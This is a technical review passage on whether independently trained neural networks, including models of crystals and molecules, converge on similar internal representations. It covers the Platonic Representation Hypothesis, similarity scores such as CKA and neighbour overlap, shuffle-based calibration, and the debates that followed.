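# Whether Independently Trained Models Converge on the Same Representations of Physical Structure

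## What it means for separately trained networks to share a representation of the physical world

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Most of the evidence for it comes from networks that process photographs and text. A narrower and in some ways cleaner question is whether two independently developed networks trained on physical systems, such as molecules, crystals, proteins, galaxies or moving bodies, learn the same internal description of the same system.

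### Two models of a crystal

Suppose two research groups each build a model that predicts the energy of a crystal. The input is a list of atoms, giving the chemical element and three coordinates of each. For table salt, the list describes a repeating block of sodium and chlorine atoms. The output is a single number, the energy of that arrangement, which a chemist can use to work out, among other things, whether the crystal is stable. Models of this kind that also predict the force on each atom are called interatomic potentials.

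Each model is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The formula is divided into layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Each resulting number belongs to one unit, or neuron. The first layer takes in a description of the atoms, and the last outputs an energy. Nobody specified what numbers the layers in between should produce. The list of numbers at one of these layers, for one crystal, is the network's representation of that crystal. If the list has 256 entries, each crystal is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and the distance between two crystals can be measured.

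Training starts with random weights. The procedure repeatedly computes energies for a batch of crystals whose energies are already known from quantum-mechanical calculations, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Because the error depends only on the energy, training doesn't directly constrain the numbers in the network's middle layers, and two runs can reach the same accuracy with quite different numbers there. At a minimum, the order of the units will differ, because unit 17 of one network has no reason to match unit 17 of the other. A useful definition of "the same representation" has to ignore such differences in labeling.

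(This is the engineer's use of the word "representation". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, contrast it with the philosopher's use, in which an internal state must also play the right role in the system before it counts as being about anything. The difference matters below.)

### Four things "the same representation" can mean

The weakest notion is that the same information is recoverable from both networks. For example, an atom's coordination number is the number of atoms immediately next to it, which is six in table salt and eight in caesium chloride. A researcher can fit a probe, a small separate predictor that takes a network's list of numbers and outputs the coordination number. If a probe works on both networks, both hold the information. However, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that two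 models can each keep everything a task needs and still differ, because they discard different information that the task does not need. A working probe also does not show whether the network uses the quantity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites language models that encode grammatical and other linguistic properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on.

In a second, stronger sense, two networks share a representation if the same inputs are neighbours in both. To test this, one can give both networks the same thousand crystals and list, for each crystal, the ten closest to it in each network's representation. If table salt's list includes potassium chloride and lithium chloride in both networks, and the lists match like this for most crystals, then both networks represent the same crystals as similar.

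Two networks can hold the same information about a crystal but give it different nearest neighbours, as a toy example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose network A represents each crystal by two numbers, volume per atom and coordination, each measured from a reference value, and places crystals P, Q and R at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). P's nearest neighbour is Q. Network B stores the first number four times as large, which moves Q to (4, 0) and makes R the nearest neighbour of P. B's last layer divides the first number by four before computing the energy, so both networks predict the same energy for every crystal. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If a network's last step multiplies the representation *h* by a matrix *W*, then for any invertible matrix *V*, a second network with representation *Vh* and last step *WV*⁻¹ has the same outputs, because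 *V*⁻¹ and *V* cancel.

Under the third notion, two networks share a representation if the distances between inputs are the same in both, or if their features are the same up to rotation. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, often as a direction in its representation space. Two clouds of points with identical distances between all pairs differ only by a shift, a rotation and perhaps a mirror flip. So network A may encode volume per atom in a single unit while network B encodes it in a mixture of forty units, and one rotation of the whole space lines them up.

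Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, although matching distances guarantee matching neighbours. For example, taking the square root of every distance leaves each crystal's list of ten nearest neighbours unchanged, but a crystal that was four times as far away as another is now only twice as far.

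The strictest requirement is that the networks compute the features with the same circuits. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out an identifiable computation. One network might compute the coordination number by giving each nearby atom a weight that decreases with distance and adding up the weights. Another might estimate it from the elements present and the density, a shortcut that works for the common crystals in its training set but fails on unusual ones. On a test set of common crystals, the two networks' representations could still have nearly the same geometry at some layer.

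*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations without similar function, and the same function with dissimilar representations. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have less freedom to differ in these ways. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the second result to nonlinear networks, where representations can vary more as the network grows beyond the size its task requires. *Representation biases* (2025) cites a related caution from neuroscience, that correlated representations need not mean corresponding computations.

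The ordering is a little rough, because a top-level match in one circuit does not guarantee that distances match overall. Two networks could share the circuit that counts neighbouring atoms and differ in everything else. Still, agreement at one level does not imply agreement at the next level up.

### The universality claim

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the field's first well-known claim of similarity across networks in *Zoom In* (2020), after spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They called the claim universality, and it was the third of three they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

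The best example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is the curve detector, a unit that responds to a curved edge at a particular orientation. The paper reports such units in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). The same four networks also contain a less obvious feature, a unit that responds when fine texture lies on one side and smooth image on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

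Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that better evidence would require characterising several features, showing that the same features form in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlated activity would not be enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are importantly different. This standard requires agreement at the highest level and is hard to meet. They added that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to study a handful of important models one at a time if it mostly failed.

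### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Four years later, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made a broader claim and used a quicker test. It proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and different kinds of input, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and captions are two sets of shadows cast by the same events in the world, and networks trained on either set recover more and more of those events.

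The hypothesis is that capable networks come to develop similar representations, and that these shared representations reflect the world. Earlier work called the first part the Anna Karenina scenario (all happy networks are alike). The hypothesis differs from universality in predicting that representations become more alike as models get larger and better, and in leaving out circuits.

The main experiment compared language models with vision models, which had no input type in common. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were vision transformers of several sizes, trained in five ways: to classify images, to fill in hidden patches (MAE), to match different views of one image (DINOv2), to match images with captions (CLIP), and to classify images after CLIP training. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and their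 captions to a language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score was the share of those ten that the two models had in common, averaged over all items. The researchers computed it for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other and kept the highest value.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also matched language models more closely.

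Agreement was low, though. The top score was 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Random pairing would give about 0.01 by Gröger and colleagues' formula, so 0.16 is far above chance but far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), which uses the same Wikipedia pairs and newer models, reports a best score of 0.143 between an image model and a language model, compared with 0.538 between two image models.

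In a second experiment, limited to vision, Huh and colleagues scored 78 image models on 19 transfer tasks and compared which of 1,000 photographs of places each model represented as similar. Models that solved more of the tasks resembled one another more than the weaker models did.

The choice of score deserves a mention, because it fixes what kind of sameness the result concerns. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a stricter score that compares all pairwise similarities at once, and saw only a very weak trend, even between models with the same type of input. They switched to neighbours on the reasoning that the precise similarity of unrelated things, an orange and Bill Gates for instance, may not matter. That is defensible, but it leaves a mismatch which Shi and colleagues spell out: the idealised learners in the 2024 argument agree on all distances, and the evidence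 is about neighbour lists. (Whether even the neighbour result survives scrutiny has since become a dispute of its own.)

Philosophers object for a different reason. A score of this kind compares relations between inputs, so it can show that two models arrange inputs alike but not what either arrangement represents. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but holds that the Platonic reading adds to the mathematics, which needs only co-occurrence statistics. Landau and Keren draw on a problem from Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs for dogs and also for horses in bad light, correlation alone cannot settle which of the two it stands for. The same problem arises for crystals if coordination and density rise together throughout a training set. A direction that tracks one then also tracks the other, and two networks can agree on that direction perfectly without anyone knowing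 which quantity it encodes.

### What "independently trained" leaves in common

Two networks count as independently trained if they come from separate runs and neither copies the other's weights. The runs can still share nearly everything else, and anything they share is another possible explanation for any agreement between the networks.

| What differs between the runs | Example with the two crystal models | What could still produce the agreement |
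|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same code and crystals, different starting weights | Architecture, data and labels |
| Architecture | One combines information from nearby atoms only, the other from all atoms | Data and labels |
| Training data | One run uses metal alloys, the other oxides | Architecture, and the method that produced the labels |
| Input type | One takes coordinates, the other a line of text describing the compound | Labels, and overlap in the materials covered |
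| Training labels | One predicts energy, the other predicts which element is missing | Architecture and data |

Agreement between networks that differ only in their seed shows that a training recipe reliably gives the same result, but it provides little evidence about the world. Even this agreement isn't guaranteed, since Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which changing only the seed altered the representation. Agreement between networks that differ in all five respects would be much harder to explain without appealing to something in the inputs.

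Published comparisons rarely isolate a single factor. Of the 78 vision models in the 2024 study, 49 shared both an architecture and a training objective but differed in the images they were trained on. The CLIP models in the main experiment had learned from captions, so they were not independent of language, and it is unsurprising that they matched the language models best. The match weakened after further training on classification. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) covers 59 scientific models, which are more varied in some respects. Their inputs include text strings for molecules, three-dimensional atomic coordinates, and the sequences and structures of proteins. Readers cannot tell from the variety of inputs alone how much data, or which labels, any two of these models have in common.

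### Why physical data makes a good test

Physicists can more or less write down the true variables behind a crystal's energy, which are the elements and positions of its atoms. Known laws constrain how these variables determine the energy. Rotating the whole crystal leaves the energy unchanged, and the force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy as that atom moves. An experimenter can therefore test whether two networks agree and, separately, whether what they agree on is physically correct. These questions are hard to separate for photographs, because nobody can write down the true variables behind a picture of a dog.

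When the variables are known, a researcher can also resolve the ambiguity about coordination and density by generating crystals in which the two vary independently and checking which one the shared direction follows. In a simulated system, the researcher can even change one variable while holding all the others fixed.

The test has three weaknesses. Designers often build rotational symmetry into the architecture, and any agreement that follows from this symmetry comes from the design rather than from training. The energies used as labels usually come from approximate calculations, so two networks trained on the same approximation may converge on its errors. Finally, Huh and colleagues limited their argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks. They noted that a narrow system, such as a program that predicts protein structure, might not converge with others because its special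 purpose may allow shortcuts detached from reality. A network that predicts only the energies of crystals looks like another such case. If so, the original 2024 hypothesis doesn't predict that these networks will converge, and it could still hold if they don't.

A model that predicts the behaviour of matter better than any physicist may do so with concepts that no physicist has. In practice, it matters whether people can translate those concepts into their own. This may be easier if separately trained networks settle on the same concepts, or the networks may just be foreign to us in the same way.

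## How similarity between representations is measured, and how the scores can mislead

To compare two crystal models, a researcher gives both the same *n* crystals and records the activations of one layer in each model. This produces two tables with one row per crystal. The tables may have different widths, such as 256 columns for model A and 1,024 for model B. A similarity score reduces the two tables to a single number. Dozens of scores exist, and they can differ widely for the same two models. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which differences between the tables don't affect it and what value two unrelated models would get.

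### Four scores

Neighbour overlap, the score from the 2024 experiment, is also called the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score or mKNN. Let Aᵢ be the set of the *k* crystals closest to crystal *i* in model A, and Bᵢ the corresponding set in model B. Then

neighbour overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / *k*

where |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of crystals on both lists. Distances count only through their order. Shifting, rotating or rescaling a representation leaves the score alone, and so does anything else that keeps each crystal's list intact, including moving whole clusters of crystals past one another.

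Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from an *n*-by-*n* table *K*. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of crystals *i* and *j* in model A: subtract the average crystal from both lists of numbers, multiply the lists entry by entry, and add up. The entry is large and positive if the two crystals lie in the same direction from the average. Model B gives a table *L* in the same way. In its usual linear form,

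linear CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖)

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling have no effect on it. Stretching a single direction does, even if the next layer undoes it.

Distance correlation applies the same formula to distances. It starts with the table of distances between crystals in model A, subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, and adds back the overall average. The result replaces *K*, and model B's distances are treated the same way. The formula then gives the square of the distance correlation, which is insensitive to the same three changes as CKA. As Shi and colleagues note, using squared distances instead gives linear CKA, so CKA gives long distances more weight than distance correlation does.

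CKNNA restricts CKA to near neighbours. Let *K*₁ be the table *K* with an entry set to zero unless *j* is one of the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* in model A, and let *L*₁ be the same for model B. Let *K*₂ and *L*₂ keep an entry only if *j* is a neighbour of *i* in both models. After the row and column averages have come off each table, as for distance correlation,

CKNNA = ⟨*K*₂, *L*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*L*₁‖)

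Rotating or uniformly rescaling the representations does not change the similarity score, and neither does shifting them if they are centred first. The score excludes inner products between crystals that are not neighbours.

### Six structures on a line

Model A places six structures, which might be two crystal forms each of silica, titania and alumina, on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. Model B places the same structures, listed in the same order, at 10, 11, 0, 1, 20 and 21. Both models place the two forms of each compound next to each other, but the middle compound is titania in model A and silica in model B.

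With *k* = 1, every structure has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap is 1.0. Choosing neighbours at random would give an overlap of 0.2 on average.

For points on a line, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of positions. Both lists average 10.5. After subtracting 10.5 from each position, the products of matching positions add up to 201.5, and the squares within each list add up to 401.5. The correlation is 201.5/401.5, or 0.502, so the linear CKA is 0.25.

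| Score | Value for the six structures | Average over all shuffles of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| CKNNA, *k* = 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Linear CKA | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The same pair of models gets a perfect score on one measure and a score barely above chance on another. Both scores are correct, because the models give each compound the same nearest neighbours but their overall layouts have almost nothing in common. Distance correlation is higher than CKA because squaring makes the single gap of 20, where the models differ, outweigh the two gaps of 10. CKNNA is below 1 even though all the neighbour lists match, because it measures inner products from the average structure. This gives almost no weight to the pair in the middle, which is a different pair in each model.

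The last column matters as much as the middle one. With these positions, shuffling produces an average squared distance correlation of 0.35, which could otherwise be mistaken for modest agreement.

### High scores from unrelated models

Gröger and colleagues found that raw scores rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common.

Part of the rise comes from width, the number *d* of columns in the table. If both representations are random noise and *d* is large compared with *n*, any two rows of either table are nearly perpendicular, so *K* and *L* both have large entries on the diagonal and entries near zero everywhere else. The matching diagonals make CKA high even though neither network has learned anything about crystals. To leading order, chance CKA grows as *d*/*n*.

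Shi and colleagues give the exact average score over all shuffles as √(PR_A × PR_B)/(*n* − 1), where PR is the participation ratio, a count of how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. For Gaussian noise with *d* columns and *n* inputs, this is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). The chance score is therefore about 0.09 with a hundred columns and a thousand inputs, 0.5 with equal numbers of each, and 0.89 with eight times as many columns as inputs. The comparisons of vision and language models behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis span nearly this whole range, with *d*/*n* between 0.19 and 8.

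CKA can overstate similarity even when two representations do have something in common. In an example from Gröger and colleagues, two representations share half their variance, and their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data. With a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA climbs towards 1 as the representations gain dimensions.

The chance score for neighbour overlap, by contrast, does not depend on how wide the networks are. Two random lists of *k* neighbours, drawn from the other *n* − 1 inputs, share *k*²/(*n* − 1) members on average, so the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1). This gives the chance level of about 0.01 for the 2024 experiment.

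Depth also inflates scores. Many comparisons, like the 2024 one, report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, since nobody knows in advance which layers should match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. This effect grows slowly (its upper bound rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs), but deeper networks also tend to be wider, and width has already raised the scores from which the best is chosen. In a simulation of pure noise, Gröger and colleagues got clearly higher best scores from networks with 128 layers than from networks with two.

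These biases make it harder to test a hypothesis about scale. If similarity scores rise simply because models are bigger, a graph of similarity against capability will slope upwards regardless of what the models learn.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

The remedy is to measure chance similarity directly, by destroying the match between inputs and repeating the whole analysis:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the crystals correctly matched, and keep the maximum, *T*.
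2. Put the crystals of model B in random order, using the same order at every layer. Model A's table salt may now face model B's quartz. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
3. Repeat step 2 with new random orders, 200 to 500 times in the published experiments.
4. Sort *T* together with all the shuffled maxima and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold *τ*. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
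5. Report zero if *T* is at or below *τ*. Otherwise report (*T* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), which keeps perfect similarity at 1.

In a made-up example, a best CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 gives a calibrated score of 0.20, and a best neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 gives 0.14. The calibrated scores are close even though the raw scores are very different.

Taking the maximum inside each shuffle matters because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best would bring back the inflation from searching. The shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of the sorted list that is at least as high as *T*. For the six structures, a random order restores all three pairs one time in fifteen, or about 6.7% of the time, so with so few inputs even their perfect neighbour score would miss the usual 5% level.

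### What survived

Gröger and colleagues reran the 2024 experiment on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They measured how closely each score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability, before and after calibration. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures the misfit that remains after rotating one representation onto the other as well as possible. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap and near 0.87 for CKNNA. Comparisons between video models and language models showed the same pattern.

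After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both kinds of score, most of them at the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The calibrated results therefore do not show that the models' overall geometry is unrelated. But convergence means that similarity grows with capability, and calibration removed most of that growth in CKA.

A further test distinguished agreement on which inputs are neighbours from agreement on how close those neighbours are. CKA can replace the inner product with a Gaussian function that falls to nearly zero beyond a chosen distance. With a very short cut-off, the score depends on the exact distances between the closest inputs. The raw scores were misleading: they were near 1.0 but fell to about zero after calibration. The models therefore agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between them, even when those distances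 were small.

On this basis, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". It is weaker than the Platonic version, which implies it. For two crystal models, it would mean that as the models improve, they agree more on which crystals are closest to any given crystal, though they may still differ in the distances between crystals and in how they arrange whole families of compounds.

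Three replies appeared within months. One disputes the neighbour result that the new hypothesis keeps, and the other two argue that the new hypothesis drops too much of the original one.

### Larger evaluation sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and in a small collection these can be quite far away. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. If the collection holds only a few cars, those will be the neighbours in both an image model and a language model, because nothing is closer. If it holds millions of pictures, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose and the language model's is a caption naming the same make, so the two no longer match even though each is closer than before.

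Koepke and colleagues tested how the number of candidate neighbours affects the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, keeping the 1,024 original queries and enlarging the collection. As the collection grew from 1,024 candidates to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. With a million candidates and *k* = 10, stronger language models no longer tended to agree more with vision. Setting *k* to 1% of the collection restored both the level of overlap and the trend. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original evidence concerned coarse categories, and that the "local" agreement that remains after calibration is the same coarse overlap.

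Chance can't explain the drop, because chance overlap was already negligible. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA still overlapped strongly in the same enlarged collections, as did two image models. The fine structure is therefore reproducible within one type of input but differs between types. A separate test on labelled photographs supports this. Scored by CKA, which a few broad directions of variation dominate, image and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two image models. Scored by the rank order of all pairwise distances, they reached only 51–58%. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words.

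Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but dispute part of the interpretation. Adding inputs at a fixed *k* shrinks each neighbourhood, so the score falls partly because the test becomes stricter. When they enlarged the whole evaluation set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap due to chance alone would fall in inverse proportion to the number of images, giving a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.57 between vision and language models, −0.21 between two vision models, and −0.01 between language models that differed only in their random seed.

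The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Changing the scale can lower the similarity score, and how far it falls depends on which types of models are compared. The rate at which the score falls as the scale changes is a useful measurement, perhaps more useful than any single score, because it describes how deep the agreement between the models goes.

Two smaller findings weaken the claim about capability. Koepke and colleagues added newer language models to the original 1,024-input test and found that agreement with vision had levelled off when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the old trend line predicted the new models' scores less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by next-word prediction or everyday language understanding, so the result depends on the measure used.

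### Spanning trees

The Aristotelian argument compares a local score that uses only neighbour lists with global scores that use distances or inner products. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, both the scale and the kind of information used. Global agreement may survive too if the score uses only which inputs are connected and ignores the distances between them.

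Their global score uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs into one network. A tree on *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both models' trees. Calibrated tree overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size. You and colleagues infer that convergence extends to global structure.

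They then made the scores sensitive to length by giving each shared link less weight the more the two models disagree about its length. At the mildest setting, where a 10% disagreement removes about a tenth of a link's weight, tree overlap kept 83% of its value. When the same disagreement removes about 60%, it kept 35%. Some decline is inevitable, since the weights can only lower the score. It is more informative that the growth with model size also flattened, for both neighbour lists and trees. That supports the distinction between connections and distances, and makes the one between local and global look less important.

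A score that compares spanning trees can still reflect only local similarity. In the six-structure example, both models' trees link the two forms of each compound. Model A's tree also links silica to titania and titania to alumina, while model B's links titania to silica and silica to alumina. Counted by individual structures, the trees share three of their five links, for a score of 0.6. All three shared links join nearest neighbours. The links between compounds, which reflect the overall layout, join different structures in the two models. Both trees link silica to titania, but they use a different form of each compound.

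Shi and colleagues show that if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree must contain the link from every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links always make up at least half of the tree. In the vision–language comparisons, they accounted for about 88% of the shared links. This is consistent with the rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues themselves report between tree overlap and neighbour overlap across model pairs. The remaining links did match more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs. But it is unsettled whether they match more as models grow, and without evidence that they do, the tree result adds little support for global convergence.

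### Whether the CKA trend was really lost

What Shi and colleagues offer in place of another hypothesis is an ordering of the criteria by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Near the top is agreement on all distances up to a common scale. Below it comes agreement on the order of all distances, then on each input's ranking of the others, then on neighbour lists. Spanning trees sit on a separate branch below the order of all distances, because neither neighbour lists nor trees determine the other. The six-structure models pass at nearest neighbours and fail at trees and at everything above. (The paper also proves which criteria repeated training runs can be expected to meet, under specific assumptions.)

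Ordering the criteria resolves some of the conflict but does not settle whether CKA really stops growing. The criticism on this point concerns step 2 of the shuffling procedure, which keeps the maximum over layers.

The CKA score expected by chance depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, which varies widely between the layers of one network. Suppose the best real match is at a layer with a chance score of 0.1, and an unrelated layer has a chance score of 0.5. The highest score across layers after shuffling will then come mostly from the unrelated layer, and the threshold will be near 0.5. If that layer uses more dimensions in bigger networks, the threshold rises with size and can cancel a real trend. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

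Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between similarity score and model size in four families of language models, where 1 means that the score always rises with size. Calibrating the maximum score lowered the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. It fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia, where the raw score grew much faster than the threshold. As predicted, the threshold followed the layer with the highest chance score in all four families. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

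That seems right, though it should not be taken to restore the case for the Platonic hypothesis. Two of the families have only three sizes each, and the trends, including those for neighbour overlap, are sensitive to preprocessing. The 2024 protocol clips extreme values before scaling every representation to unit length. Leaving out the clipping reversed the middle-layer trend for BLOOMZ, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

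Studies disagree on how much calibration affects debiased CKA, a version of CKA that removes the diagonal entries that cause the width problem. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should barely affect it. Shi and colleagues found, as expected, that trends changed by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues report that the trend of their unbiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all model pairs at once and against capability instead of size, but it is unclear whether this explains the discrepancy.

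Vision and language models differ in which inputs they place far apart, and rescaling the distances does not remove the difference. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting one set of distances to the other. Allowing any order-preserving curve explained at most about a thousandth more of the mismatch than a straight line did. This counts against a charitable reading of the Aristotelian result, in which two models order all distances the same way but one stretches short distances and the other compresses them.

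### Checks for a study of physical data

The dispute has so far concerned images, captions, sound and video. Some of the same problems are worse for molecules and materials, and the most serious concerns the shuffle. Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles that respect the groups. Physical datasets are nearly always grouped. Suppose a dataset contains 100 simulation snapshots of each of ten molecules, and two models both keep each molecule's snapshots together but arrange them at random within the group. Their neighbour overlap at *k* = 10 is 10/99, or about 0.10, ten times what a full shuffle gives. This overlap reflects only which molecule each snapshot shows, which a chemical formula would reveal. Shuffling only within each molecule raises the chance level to about 0.10, the correct baseline for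 a claim about atomic positions.

Successive snapshots of one simulation are also almost identical, so they will be neighbours in any sensible representation, including the raw coordinates. The evaluation set should be thinned until the remaining snapshots are no longer near-duplicates. Photographs can cause the same problem. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but most of the matches that survived in their largest collections were near-duplicates that the filtering had missed.

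Neighbour overlap can fall when one input to a model corresponds to several inputs to another. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, so a model given only their composition represents them identically, while a model given their atomic coordinates represents them differently. In tests where one caption matched several images, this ambiguity alone lowered neighbour overlap. Studies that pair chemical strings with three-dimensional structures should report how many structures share each string and count matches accordingly.

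It makes sense to report neighbour overlap at both a fixed *k* and a fixed share of the data, over several evaluation set sizes, together with debiased CKA or another distance-based score. Researchers should choose the layers before seeing the results, or show the calibrated maximum over layers next to the score for a fixed layer. They should also repeat the analysis with the representations normalised differently.

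Shuffling also doesn't separate what a network has learned from what its designers built in, such as rotational symmetry. Scoring untrained copies of each model, and a simple hand-made description such as composition plus density, shows how much agreement arises without any learning. Training the same model twice from different seeds shows how much agreement is attainable. An overlap of 0.3 between two models is close to that limit if retraining gives 0.35, but far below it if retraining gives 0.95.

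Showing convergence requires a trend across models, and most comparisons include too few models to establish one. With three model sizes, the similarity scores can fall in six orders, so they would rise steadily with size by chance one time in six. Researchers should also decide beforehand how to measure which models are better, for example by the error in predicted forces on unfamiliar compounds, because for language models, whether the trend continued depended on the benchmark chosen.

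## When theory says two networks must agree

A trend in similarity scores would be easier to believe if there were a reason to expect it. Huh and colleagues proposed three reasons, which they called hypotheses and supported with informal arguments rather than proofs.

The multitask scaling hypothesis holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that must predict a crystal's hardness, colour and melting point as well as its energy can discard much less of the information that distinguishes crystals than one that predicts only energy. The capacity hypothesis holds that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, while small networks each end up with a different compromise. The simplicity bias hypothesis holds that training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data, and more strongly in larger networks.

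The multitask claim is true but weak. An extra task can only shrink the set of representations that work, and no number of tasks will shrink it to one. More tasks force a network to keep more information, but they don't determine the geometry of its representation. If the last step for each task is linear, the network can multiply its representation by any invertible matrix and undo this in the last step, however many tasks there are.

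The capacity claim depends on its condition, "if there is one." If many representations are equally good, a larger network can reach more of them, so size alone gives no reason to expect agreement.

That leaves simplicity as the basis for selecting among equivalent representations. Huh and colleagues point to explicit penalties such as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, and to a tendency of deep networks to find simple fits even without a penalty. For this to produce convergence, training must favour some of the equivalent representations over others, and it must favour the same ones in separate runs. Most of the theory below is about whether these conditions hold.

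Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of observation, such as an image or a caption, corresponds one-to-one with these events. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of two observations' representations equals a constant plus the observations' pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. The one-to-one correspondence makes these frequencies the same for images and captions, so a learner trained on images and one trained on captions arrive at the same inner products up to a constant, and therefore at the same distances between representations.

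The argument works if its premises hold. One premise is that observations lose no information, but Huh and colleagues note that real observations do, as a caption does. A less obvious premise, that both learners have the same kind of objective, also matters.

### What unlabelled data leave open

A model's representation is identifiable if the data and objective determine it up to a stated set of transformations. Classical statistics uses a stricter standard, under which two parameter settings that give the same predictions must be the same setting. Neural networks can't meet that standard because reordering the hidden neurons changes the weights but not the function, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. So the useful question is how large the set of transformations is.

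Without labels, the range of representations that fit the data equally well is enormous. The standard setting for this problem is independent component analysis, in which an unknown function mixes hidden, statistically independent quantities and a learner tries to recover them from the result alone. This is possible when the mixing is linear and the quantities are non-Gaussian. For nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many solutions give independent components, a result that *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) calls a fundamental non-identifiability.

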